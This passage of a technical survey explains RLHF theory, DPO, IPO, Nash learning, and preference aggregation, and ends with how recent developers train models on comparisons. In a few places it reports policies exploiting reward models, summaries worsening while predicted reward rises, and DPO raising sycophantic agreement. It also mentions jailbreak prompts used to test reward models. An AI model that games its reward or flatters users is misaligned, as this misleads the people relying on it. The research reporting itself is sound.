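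A developer could learn more from comparisons held out of training. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 of them are enough to measure the reward model's accuracy to within 5 percentage points with 95% probability, however many features the model has. This estimate doesn't cover accuracy on responses unlike those in the test, but it doesn't require preferences to follow the Bradley–Terry model.

### Why bounds grow exponentially with the reward range

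The logistic curve is nearly flat where one response almost always wins. Increasing the gap between two responses' scores from 0 to 0.1 raises the probability of winning from 50% to 52.5%, but increasing it from 5 to 5.1 raises it only from 99.33% to 99.39%. Measuring the gap with a standard error of 0.1 therefore takes about 400 comparisons when the two responses are equally good and about 15,000 when the gap is 5. For large gaps, each additional point multiplies the number of comparisons needed by e, or about 2.7.

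The bound by Zhu and colleagues grows even faster. The number of comparisons is proportional to 1/γ², so each additional point of R multiplies it by about e², or 7.4. Part of this growth comes from the proof, which allows for as much noise in lopsided comparisons as in close ones, although the results of lopsided comparisons hardly vary. The proof also uses the smallest slope for every pair, even though many of the responses people compare are similar in quality. The factor κ in *Dueling RL* grows exponentially for the same reason.

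*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) argues that this is a serious limitation for language models, because one response is often plainly better than another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a win rate close to 100% implies a very large reward gap. Xie and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that learners that collect comparisons during training might be unable to avoid the exponential factor. The 2025 paper disproved this with an algorithm, SE-POPO, which it presents as the first to avoid the factor.

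According to *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), later work avoids the exponential factor by optimizing *preference regret*. Pacchiano and colleagues define this, for a round in which the learner compares policies π₁ and π₂, as

½ [P(π* beats π₁) + P(π* beats π₂) − 1]

where π* is the best policy. This is half the regret that Yue and Joachims used for search engines in 2009.

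Preference regret makes large gaps less important. If both policies trail the best one by 5 points, the regret for the round is 0.493, and if they trail by 10 points, it is 0.49995. The learner therefore gains little from distinguishing a gap of 5 from a gap of 10, which is the step that takes so many comparisons. The drawback is that a bad response and a disastrous one add almost the same regret. Pacchiano and colleagues proved that preference regret and ordinary regret differ by at most a constant factor when the range of scores is small. The difference can be much greater when the range is large.

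### When a good fit leads to a bad choice

A small average error doesn't guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues proved this with an example that has four responses, three features, and true weights of −1, 0.1 and 0.9.

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0 | −0.9 |
| B | 1, 0, 0 | −1 |
| C | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| D | 0, 1, 0 | 0.1 |

Suppose people compare A with B 9,999 times and B with C once. The comparisons of A with B give an accurate estimate of the second weight, because A and B differ only in the second feature. The estimate of the first weight depends entirely on the single comparison of B with C, which B has a 27% chance of winning even though it is worse.

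If B wins, the likelihood always increases with the first weight, so the estimate of that weight is the largest value the limits on the weights allow, about 1.36. The reward model then gives A a score of 1.46 and D a score of about 0.1. A policy that maximizes the score picks A, although D is better by one point.

This mistake adds little to the average error. The first weight is off by 2.36, but that affects only one comparison in 10,000, so the root-mean-square error is about 0.024. Adding more comparisons of A with B would reduce the average error further without changing the choice. Zhu and colleagues proved that the expected loss is at least 0.1 however many comparisons there are, as long as people compare B with C only once.

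Stiennon and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in 2020, when summaries got worse while their predicted reward kept rising. The theorem shows that such a failure can happen even with a correct Bradley–Terry model and no neural network, but it doesn't prove that their policy failed for the same reason.

### Subtracting the uncertainty

The remedy, which theorists call *pessimism*, is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each predicted reward before choosing. Zhu and colleagues consider all the weights compatible with the comparisons and choose the policy whose lowest expected reward across these weights is highest.

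In the example, suppose the uncertainty about a weight is 3 divided by the square root of the number of comparisons that bear on it. (The 3 is only for illustration.) The uncertainty is then 3 for the first weight and 0.03 for the second.

| Response | Predicted reward | Penalty | Cautious score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.46 | 3.00 | −1.54 |
| B | 1.36 | 3.00 | −1.64 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

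The policy now picks D, although nobody compared D with anything. The comparisons of A with B had already shown the value of D's only feature.

In general, the cautious policy falls short of the best one by at most the error bound above multiplied by a measure of how well the comparisons cover the best policy's responses. The comparisons don't need to cover every bad response, because the penalty keeps the policy away from responses about which little is known. Zhu and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor for problems with the same degree of coverage. In simulations of the four-response example with 10 to 500 comparisons, the cautious policy's shortfall shrank as the data grew, while the ordinary policy's did not.

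Zhu and colleagues see this as a theoretical reason for InstructGPT's KL penalty, which also keeps the policy near familiar text, but the two methods are only partly alike. The KL penalty depends on how likely a response is under the reference policy, whereas the cautious method's penalty depends on how much information the comparisons provide about the response's reward. A response can be common under the reference policy and still have features that no comparison has tested. Another difference is that the theorem applies to a policy that always picks the response with the highest cautious score, while OpenAI trained its policy gradually with PPO. Zhu and colleagues left the analysis of that full procedure for later.

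### Whole rankings or separate pairs

OpenAI split each ranking into pairs and treated the pairs as independent. Zhu and colleagues compared this with fitting the Plackett–Luce model to whole rankings. If that model is correct, both methods approach the true weights as the data grow, but treating the pairs as independent makes the estimate less precise.

With enough data, the whole-ranking method is more precise than splitting each ranking into pairs. In simulations with three features and rankings of four or nine responses, it had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger for nine. The finite-data bounds favor splitting, however, because the bound for whole rankings of K responses has an extra factor of K², which is 81 for nine responses. Zhu and colleagues think this factor comes from a loose proof.

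The Plackett–Luce model can also have implausible implications. Under this model, comparisons within a ranking are independent if they have no response in common. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) point out in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that ranking four copies of response A and four copies of response B together would therefore give four independent comparisons of A with B. They doubt that a real person would rank identical copies independently.

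### Turning comparisons back into rewards

The main result of Wang and colleagues is a way to use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm when only comparisons are available. They place an interface between the algorithm and the people. It keeps a set of reward functions that fit the answers so far, along with one fixed trajectory as a baseline. When the algorithm asks for the reward of a new trajectory, the interface proceeds as follows:

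1. It checks whether all the remaining reward functions roughly agree on how much better or worse the trajectory is than the baseline. If they do, it returns that number without asking anyone.
2. If they disagree, it asks people to compare the trajectory with the baseline many times.
3. It uses the link function in reverse to convert the share of wins into a reward.
4. It discards the reward functions that no longer fit, and returns the reward.

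The algorithm needs no more experience of the environment than it would with true rewards, provided it can tolerate small errors in them. The number of questions depends on how complex the set of possible reward functions is, not on how long the algorithm trains. When the number of states and actions is finite and people compare single steps, the number of questions is at most of the order of

H²S²A² / (α²ε²)

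apart from logarithmic factors. Here α is the smallest slope of the link function, so this bound also grows exponentially with the reward range.

Wang and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences is technically not much harder than learning from rewards. This is less encouraging for a developer who pays raters, because step 2 requires a number of repeated comparisons proportional to d log(d/δ) / (ε₀²α²), where d measures the complexity of the reward functions and ε₀ is the permitted error. With d = 10, δ = 0.05, and ε₀ = α = 0.1, this is about 530,000 independent judgments of the same two trajectories, before multiplying by a constant. Wang and colleagues also designed a more specialized algorithm that compares each new trajectory with the baseline only once, and whose bound grows more slowly with d.

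They also proved that the link function has to be known. Suppose a good outcome beats a middling one 73% of the time, and the middling one beats a bad one 88% of the time. The logistic curve turns these figures into gaps in value of 1 and 2. A gamble with a 60% chance of the good outcome and a 40% chance of the bad one is then worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2 relative to the middling outcome, so the middling outcome is better. Under another curve, the gaps could be 1 and 1.2, which makes the gamble worth 0.12 and reverses the choice. Comparisons of these outcomes can't show which curve is right. Developers who use the Bradley–Terry formula therefore also make an assumption about which risks are worth taking.

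For preferences that no score can represent, Wang and colleagues treated finding a von Neumann winner as a game between two learners. If people judge trajectories only by how they end, two copies of a suitable reinforcement learning algorithm can find an approximate winner by playing against each other.

### Choosing which responses to compare

A developer who can still collect comparisons can also deal with uncertainty by asking about whatever is uncertain. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the pair whose difference in features is least covered by earlier comparisons. In the four-response example, this rule would first choose a pair that differs in the first feature. If people compared B with C 100 times, the chance that B would win more often than C would be below 1 in 100,000. Those 100 comparisons would thus correct an error that further comparisons of A with B would not correct, however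 many were collected.

A learner that collects data while it trains can add a bonus for uncertainty to the predicted reward, instead of subtracting a penalty as the cautious method does. This approach, called *optimism*, leads the learner to try responses that might be very good. If they turn out to be bad, people's answers correct the estimate. With a fixed set of comparisons, no new answers would correct it, so caution is better. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a growing number of methods that add such a bonus to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The paper cites Dwaracherla and colleagues for the view that active exploration leads language models to more varied responses with higher rewards.

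These methods justify the theory better than its numerical bounds do. An algorithm can work well even if its proof greatly overstates how many comparisons it needs, as Xu and colleagues' test on the grid showed. The case for the theory therefore depends on experiments, and a small simulated problem is weak evidence about a language model, whose features change during training and whose uncertainty is hard to measure.

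Results from language models are mixed. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, selecting data by how much a few networks disagree did not beat random selection. This is stronger evidence against the common use of disagreement to approximate uncertainty than against the rule that Zhu and colleagues propose, because the networks can agree with one another and all be wrong.

In Anthropic's experiment with human labels, crowdworkers preferred the policy whose data included responses from improved models. The theorem on cautious policies gives a reason to expect this, since comparisons of better responses cover more of what a good policy will write. The theorem appeared a year later, so Anthropic's team did not get the idea from it.

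## Direct preference optimization and alternatives to the Bradley–Terry model

OpenAI's procedure for InstructGPT requires training a separate reward model and then using reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of compute and is often unstable. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that a language model can be trained directly on comparisons without either step. The method can be derived in a few lines of algebra.

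### Deriving DPO

RLHF looks for the policy π with the highest reward after the KL penalty. For a prompt x, it maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

over the policy's responses y, where ρ is the reference policy. Now define another policy, π*, which reweights the reference policy's responses according to their rewards:

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of ρ(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

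r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

If we put this expression into the quantity that RLHF maximizes, ρ cancels and leaves

β log Z(x) − β × (KL divergence of π from π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*, so the best policy is π*.

Suppose the reference policy picks response A 80% of the time and response B 20% of the time, A has a reward of 0 and B has a reward of 1, and β is 0.5. The weights are 0.8 × e⁰ = 0.8 for A and 0.2 × e² = 1.48 for B, so their sum Z is 2.28. The best policy picks A 35% of the time and B 65% of the time.

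Ziegler and colleagues had already given the formula for π* in 2019. They used it to check PPO in a test with an automatic review rater, estimating the highest possible reward at each KL divergence by sampling many continuations from the reference policy and reweighting them. After training on two million continuations, PPO was still well short of this maximum, though longer training closed most of the gap. The formula is hard to use for generating text because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response.

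DPO avoids Z(x) by using the formula in reverse. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and β log Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt. It therefore cancels:

r(x, winner) − r(x, loser) = β log [π*(winner|x) / ρ(winner|x)] − β log [π*(loser|x) / ρ(loser|x)]

In the example, with B as the winner, the right side is 0.59 − (−0.41) = 1, which is the difference in rewards. The last step is to replace π* with the policy in training and put the difference into the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood:

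loss = −average of log σ(β log [π(winner|x) / ρ(winner|x)] − β log [π(loser|x) / ρ(loser|x)])

The developer can compute every term from the probabilities that two language models give to responses people have already compared. Each update makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely. The more the policy's implied rewards favor the loser, the larger the update. Its weight is 0.88 if they favor the loser by 2 and 0.12 if they favor the winner by 2. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

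### What DPO removes and what it keeps

DPO has no separate reward network but keeps the Bradley–Terry model of human judgment. Rafailov and colleagues describe it as fitting a "reparametrized Bradley-Terry model". They proved that any reward function can be written in the form DPO uses after shifting it by a constant for each prompt, which comparisons do not determine.

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues identify two approximations in RLHF. The first replaces comparisons with a score for each response. The second relies on the reward model to score new responses that the policy generates. DPO avoids only the second, and the policy still has to generalize to prompts not in the data.

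DPO also learns only from the responses in its dataset, whereas PPO gets further information from new responses that the policy generates throughout training and the reward model scores. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out another weakness, which is that DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the winner's and the loser's probabilities. If both probabilities halve, the loss stays the same, even though the lost probability has moved to responses that nobody compared.

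In the summarization task from 2020, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. People who compared the two methods preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither method had trained on, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 36% of the time and PPO's 26% of the time. These models had at most 6 billion parameters, so the results support DPO as a method that needs less compute at that size, but they don't show whether the same is true of larger models.

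Unlike the InstructGPT paper, *Direct Preference Optimization* cites work on dueling bandits, including the von Neumann winner. Rafailov and colleagues did not use dueling bandit algorithms because those algorithms receive new comparisons as they learn, while DPO starts from a fixed set.

### When people disagree

Suppose 55% of people rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to both B and C. But if people compare each pair 100 times, A wins 110 comparisons in total, B wins 145 and C wins 45. When every pair is compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit orders responses by their total wins, so B gets the highest score.

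| Result | Actual share | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 55% | 37% |
| A beats C | 55% | 73% |
| B beats C | 100% | 82% |

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgment but is not an input to the reward model. In this example, the hidden context is the group a person belongs to. They proved that, given unlimited data, uniformly chosen pairs and a separate score for each response, the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, their average chance of winning.

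A developer who pools many people's comparisons is therefore using a voting rule, perhaps without knowing it. Under this rule, people can gain by lying. If the 55% falsely rank C above B, B's total falls to 90, C's rises to 100, and A wins with 110.

Whether B is the wrong choice depends on how strongly people prefer one response to another. If each step down the ranking lowers everyone's utility by the same amount, B is the best response on average. If the majority needs A and hardly cares about the difference between B and C, A may be much better. Both cases produce the same comparisons, and Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no deterministic algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from such data. In their example, a chatbot serves college applicants, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Training therefore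 makes the chatbot mention the grant less, although a minority depends on it.

The ranking also depends on how often each pair is compared. B's lead comes from its wins over C. If the data contain fewer than one comparison of B with C for every eight of A with B and eight of A with C, the same model ranks A first, although nobody's preferences have changed.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also found effects of hidden context in Anthropic's data, where some comparisons are about helpfulness and others about harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 52% of the prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained only on harmlessness and 25% for one trained on both.

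Their remedy is a reward model that outputs a distribution of scores for each response. With one version, judging responses by a value near the bottom of the distribution reduced the 25% to 13%. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. This approach resembles the cautious policies of Zhu and colleagues, but it penalizes conflict between judgments, which more data would not remove.

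### Overruling a unanimous preference

Voting theorists judge rules by axioms. *Pareto optimality* requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires the scores to follow the majority on every pair, provided the majority's choices form a ranking that the model can represent. The example with A, B and C violates pairwise majority consistency. Borda count satisfies Pareto optimality, but *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proved that a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features can violate both axioms.

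In a version of their example, each response has two features, with values (2, 1) for A, (1, 1) for B and (0, 0) for C. Sixty percent of people like both features equally and rank the responses A, B, C. The other 40% dislike the first feature, ignore the second, and rank the responses C, B, A. The best-fitting weights are about 0.27 for the first feature and 0 for the second.

Adding a near-copy of each response hardly changes the fit. We give C's copy the features (−0.01, 0.02). Both groups prefer this copy to C, the first group because its features add up to more and the second group because it has less of the first feature. The reward model still scores it slightly lower than C, because almost all the weight is on the first feature.

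Replacing the Bradley–Terry loss with another common loss would not help, because the theorem covers a wide range of convex losses. However, the reversal in this example is tiny and would barely affect a policy. The theorem shows that such reversals can happen, but not that they are common or large.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, proved that Pareto optimality can fail even when the reward model is more flexible, such as a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network with one hidden layer. They treat each "voter" as a principle, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, so a failure means that a response gets a higher reward than another that is better on every principle.

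They attribute this to disagreement, which limits how large the weights can grow. Under this limit, training reduces the loss most by fitting types of comparison that are common or involve large differences in features. The model can therefore get a rare comparison wrong even when everyone agrees on it.

This suggests changing the data instead of the model. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that Pareto optimality holds again for linear reward models if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space equally and all feature differences have the same length. Developers can rescale the lengths, but equal coverage may require reweighting the data or collecting more. Majority consistency still fails, though they doubt that it is always desirable, because when two groups disagree, it requires the reward to switch completely from one group's preferences to the other's as the first group's share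 falls from 51% to 49%.

Ge and colleagues designed a voting rule that satisfies both axioms without special data. It replaces the loss with a combinatorial procedure, so it does not fit easily into how developers train neural networks.

### How much average utility can be lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much a wrong order harms people, which the axioms do not. It defines *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the learned policy. The paper assumes that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and follows a separate Bradley–Terry model, in which the log odds of choosing one response over another are b times the difference in their utilities. A larger b means more consistent choices.

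Suppose b is 5. For 20% of people, response A has a utility of 1 and all the others have 0. For the remaining 80%, A has 0 and the others have 0.1. The minority almost always picks A, while the majority picks another response over A only 62% of the time. These effects cancel, so every pair splits about evenly. A's average utility is 0.2 and that of the others is 0.08, but even unlimited comparison data would not distinguish A from the others.

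If each person answers only one question, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(b/2) × (1 + e^−b) / (1 − e^−b)

which is 2.5 for b = 5. Without a KL limit, the distortion of RLHF is at most the square of this number, or 6.4. With a KL limit, it can grow exponentially with b. In this analysis DPO has the same distortion as RLHF, because the two find the same policy.

The KL limit can make things worse. Suppose b is 10 and the reference policy almost never writes response C. Nearly everyone gives C a utility of 1, A 0.1 and B 0, but one person in a thousand gives B a utility of 1 and both A and C 0. A and B almost always lose to C, but B wins slightly more often than A because of that one person in a thousand. If comparisons with C outnumber those of A with B by more than about 1,100 to 1, the Bradley–Terry fit puts B above A. The KL limit prevents the policy from choosing C, so it chooses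 B, although A has 100 times the average utility of B.

This case arises only when the dataset is quite unlike the policy's own responses. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can perform when the comparisons come from the reference policy, which is closer to common practice. They are also concerned about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits a single Bradley–Terry model to users' votes and shows new and highly ranked models more often.

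### Identity preference optimization

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed a more general objective, which maximizes the average of

Ψ(probability that y beats y′)

minus the KL penalty. The policy writes y, and a fixed policy writes y′. Ψ can be any function that never decreases. As *MallowsPO* (2024) explains, choosing the log odds for Ψ gives DPO, because the log odds undo the logistic curve and return the difference in scores. *Identity preference optimization* (IPO) leaves the probability unchanged, so the policy maximizes its win rate against the fixed policy. The loss is

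average of (log [π(winner|x) / ρ(winner|x)] − log [π(loser|x) / ρ(loser|x)] − 1/(2β))²

For each pair, IPO's loss is therefore smallest at a fixed gap between the two log ratios, while DPO's loss always falls as the gap grows. When people disagree about a pair, each loss is smallest at a particular gap, which the table gives for β = 0.1.

| Share who prefer the first response | Best gap, DPO | Best gap, IPO |
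|---|---|---|
| 55% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 11 | 2.5 |
| 95% | 29 | 4.5 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | 5 |

The last row matters most, because a pair with only one judgment always looks unanimous. DPO can then drive the loser's probability towards zero whatever β is, so the KL penalty stops working. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes an artificial bandit experiment in which DPO overfit this way and IPO did not.

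*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proved that a policy can reach zero IPO loss and still favor the losing response, because IPO's fixed gap is measured relative to the reference policy. If the reference policy makes the loser 1,000 times as likely as the winner, a log-ratio gap of 5 still leaves the loser about seven times as likely.

IPO does not rely on the Bradley–Terry model, but it doesn't settle the disagreement over A, B and C. Against an opponent that picks each response a third of the time, A wins 53% of the time, B 65% and C 32%, so IPO also favors B. A win rate against a fixed mix of opponents is a form of Borda count.

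### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replaced the fixed opponent with the strongest one. They train a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates the probability that people prefer the first. They then look for the policy

π* = the policy whose lowest win rate against any other policy is highest

This is the von Neumann winner from work on dueling bandits, with a language model's distribution over responses as the lottery. In the example, it always picks A, which beats both alternatives.

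A preference model can represent cycles, and with enough data its estimate for a pair doesn't depend on which other pairs people compared. Munos and colleagues point out that when different types of people together produce a cycle, the Nash policy spreads its choices across responses, while RLHF picks a single response and can switch to another after a tiny change in the mix of people. But the Nash policy can also change abruptly if, for example, the group that ranks A first shrinks from 55% to 49%. B then beats both rivals, and without a KL penalty the policy switches from always choosing A to always choosing B.

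Their algorithm, Nash-MD, adds a KL penalty with weight τ to the game and repeats three steps:

1. It forms an opponent by blending the current policy with the reference policy.
2. It calculates each response's chance of beating this opponent.
3. It multiplies the opponent's probability for each response by e^(η × that chance), where η sets the step size, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

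After T rounds, the KL divergence between the solution and the current policy is at most

8 / (τ²(T + 1))

With τ = 0.1, the bound is 0.1 after 8,000 rounds. The guarantee covers the last policy, whereas many earlier algorithms guarantee only the average of all their policies, and using that average would require storing many copies of a language model. However, the proof assumes that the policy has a separate probability for every response and that the preferences are known exactly. For neural networks, Munos and colleagues replaced the steps with a policy gradient method that the proof does not cover.

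Munos and colleagues tested this method on summarization, with PaLM 2 as the judge. The best version beat an RLHF model 60% of the time, while a version trained only against the starting model beat the RLHF model 15% of the time, so the choice of opponent mattered a great deal. They warn that the experiment doesn't establish an advantage over RLHF, because the two methods used different learned models and the team had not tuned the settings thoroughly.

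The theoretical case for Nash learning is stronger. Gölz and colleagues proved that it achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee, regardless of the reference policy or which pairs people compare. For b = 5, its average utility is at least 39% of the best possible within the KL limit.

### Judging behavior by its regret

The regret model of Knox and colleagues changes a different assumption. In this model, people judge a segment by how far it falls short of optimal behavior, not by the rewards inside it. The term "regret" has a different meaning in bandit theory.

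The two models make the same predictions for single answers. Both responses start from the same prompt and nothing follows them, so they differ in regret by as much as they differ in reward. In a conversation, the predictions can differ. Suppose the best possible total reward from some point onward is 8. A clarifying question earns 0 now but leaves 8 still attainable, so its regret is 0. A hasty guess earns 3 now but leaves at most 2 to earn later, so its regret is 8 − (3 + 2) = 3. A model based on the rewards in the segment predicts that people prefer the guess 95% of the time, while the regret model predicts that they prefer the question 95% of the time.

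The algebra behind DPO extends to this model. If actions have certain outcomes and the KL penalty applies at every step, then for the best policy

β log [π*(action|state) / ρ(action|state)] = reward + value of the next state − value of the current state

This is the action's negative regret when the values include future penalties. Adding these terms over a segment gives its score, so a developer can train a policy on segments without a reward model. With one step per segment, the method reduces to DPO. However, raters have to judge what could still happen after a segment ends, which may be hard in an unfamiliar task.

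### Does a reward only need the right order?

In 2024, Sun and colleagues defended reward models by arguing that a reward only needs to rank responses in the right order. If a developer generates many responses and keeps the one with the highest score, any reward function that ranks them in the same order leads to the same choice, so it doesn't matter whether human errors follow the logistic curve.

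Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a result that supports this defense. If hidden context adds independent, identically distributed variation to each response's utility, then under mild conditions a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the responses by average utility, even if the variation does not produce a logistic curve.

With a KL penalty, however, the sizes of the gaps between rewards also matter. Suppose β is 1 and the reference policy is equally likely to produce each of three responses. If their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, the best policy produces the middle response 24% of the time. Raising the middle reward to 1.9 preserves the order but increases this to 44%.

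The defense also assumes there is a right order. In the example with A, B and C, the variation differs between responses, because the groups disagree much more about A than about B. Correct ordering is a good answer to doubts about the logistic curve, but it leaves open whose order the reward should follow.

### A recent comparison of losses

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability for each rating on a fixed scale. The predicted chance that one response beats another is the chance that a rating drawn for the first is higher than one drawn for the second. The Bradley–Terry model is a special case of the continuous version, in which the ratings follow Gumbel distributions of the same shape. The new model can represent a response that some people rate very high and others very low.

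The table compares the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter version with that of a 27-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model from the AI company DeepSeek.

| Benchmark | Bradley–Terry | Distribution of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Reward Bench | 81.7% | 91.3% |
| PPE-P | 68.3% | 63.9% |
| PPE-C | 66.7% | 66.1% |
| RMB | 57.9% | 75.6% |

The new model has a higher average (74.2% against 68.6%), but the Bradley–Terry model did better on two of the four benchmarks. Reward Bench is also weak evidence, since some models' training data are known to overlap with it. The averages don't isolate the effect of the loss either, because the two reward models started from different language models. A cleaner test would be to train the same network on the same comparisons with each loss, then have people judge the resulting policies.

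## How developers use comparisons in 2025 and 2026

Developers still train language models on comparisons, but in their published recipes, people make few of the comparisons. A language model usually judges the pairs, and some pairs are not judged. Where a program can test whether an answer is correct, developers often use the test result as the reward instead of comparisons.

### Five published recipes

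Five technical reports show the range of current practice. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a fully open model from the nonprofit Ai2. The chipmaker NVIDIA published *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), and the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) presents CompassMax-V3-Thinking, a model from the online shopping company Shopee.

| Model | Who or what judges | What the judgments are for | Which responses meet |
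|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | Nobody; the larger model's response always wins | DPO | One from each of two other models |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | A language model trained on human judgments | Reward | Neighbors in a ring of 16 |
| CompassMax-V3-Thinking | A language model trained on a fixed set of preferences | Reward of 1 or 0 | Each response and a reference answer |
| DeepSeek-V4 | The policy itself, guided by written criteria | Reward | Not disclosed |
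| Nemotron 3 Ultra | A language model | Picking answers to imitate | Several responses to one prompt |

None of these steps uses a Bradley–Terry reward model, and none of the disclosed rules selects pairs by how informative their comparison would be for training.

All five reports use *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a successor to PPO. The policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and the update favors those that score above the group's average:

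advantage of response i = rᵢ − average reward of the group

If four responses earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, their advantages are 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the advantages, so GRPO needs only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, which the Bradley–Terry model can supply. Many versions also divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Ai2 left this step out because it gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail.

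### Pairs that nobody judged

Ai2 trained Olmo 3 Think, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, on demonstrations, and then built 200,000 pairs of responses for DPO. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred response in each pair, and a Qwen3 model about one-fiftieth the size wrote the rejected one. No person or program checked which response was better.

Ai2 had first tried training Olmo to imitate more of the larger model's answers, which made Olmo worse. Using DPO to train it to prefer the same kind of answers over much weaker ones improved it. DPO raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 66.2 to 70.7, and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 75.8 to 81.9.

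DPO's loss contains the Bradley–Terry formula, which can determine how far apart two items are only if the weaker one sometimes wins. In this data the larger model always wins, so the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Ai2 found it had to stop training early to get good results, as we would expect from such data.

Training on the pairs can also give a model traits that nobody intended. For a version of Olmo 3 that does not write out its reasoning, Ai2 combined 125,000 unjudged pairs, 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter model went along with users' beliefs. The rate more than doubled after DPO, and later reinforcement learning did not undo the increase. Training on the unjudged pairs alone led to more of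 this agreement than training on the judged pairs alone.

### Judges that write a critique first

A *generative reward model* is a language model that reads a prompt and one or more responses, writes out its reasoning about them, and then gives a verdict. *CE-RM* (2026) notes that most of these models judge responses in pairs.

NVIDIA trained the judge for Nemotron 3 Nano on its own collection of human judgments, on votes from the public leaderboard Arena and on synthetic safety data. The judge gives each of two responses a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. It also gives the pair a ranking score from 1, if the first response is far better, to 6, if the second is. Its own reward in training is

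−10 × (1 if the format is wrong) − |error in score 1| − |error in score 2| − |error in ranking|

If the human labels are 4, 2 and 2 and the judge answers 5, 2 and 1, its reward is −2. Unlike the usual Bradley–Terry loss, the formula uses the strength of people's preferences. It contains no probability of winning and no link function.

The policy then generates 16 responses to each prompt. Comparing every pair would take 120 judgments, so NVIDIA arranges the responses in a ring and compares each one with its two neighbors, which takes only 16 judgments. A response's reward is the average of its helpfulness scores from its two matches. If both responses in a match get the same score, the ranking breaks the tie. Suppose a response scores 4 in both matches and ties only in the second, where the ranking is 2 in its favor. The tiebreak adds 3.5 − 2 = 1.5 to its second score, so its reward is (4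 + 5.5)/2 = 4.75.

If the judge reported only wins and losses, the Bradley–Terry model could not produce useful scores from such a ring. The scores have a finite best fit only if every response beats the next one around the ring, and then all 16 scores are equal. NVIDIA's shortcut works because the judge returns ratings on an absolute scale. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which describes a later model, uses more compute to compare all pairs and get a better training signal.

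Shopee uses a simpler rule, in which the reward is 1 if the judge considers a response at least as good as a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. The average reward is therefore a win rate against a fixed reference, much as in identity preference optimization. The training signal weakens as the policy improves, because a group of responses with identical rewards gives GRPO nothing to learn from. If responses match or beat the reference 95% of the time, every response earns a 1 in about two-thirds of groups of eight.

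These judges bring back the online collection that Ziegler and colleagues gave up in 2019. Because the judges are programs, they can compare the current policy's responses immediately, at every step. But Shopee freezes its judge before the policy starts training, so the fresh comparisons contain no new information about what people want. Ibarz and colleagues found in 2018 that policies could exploit a frozen reward model.

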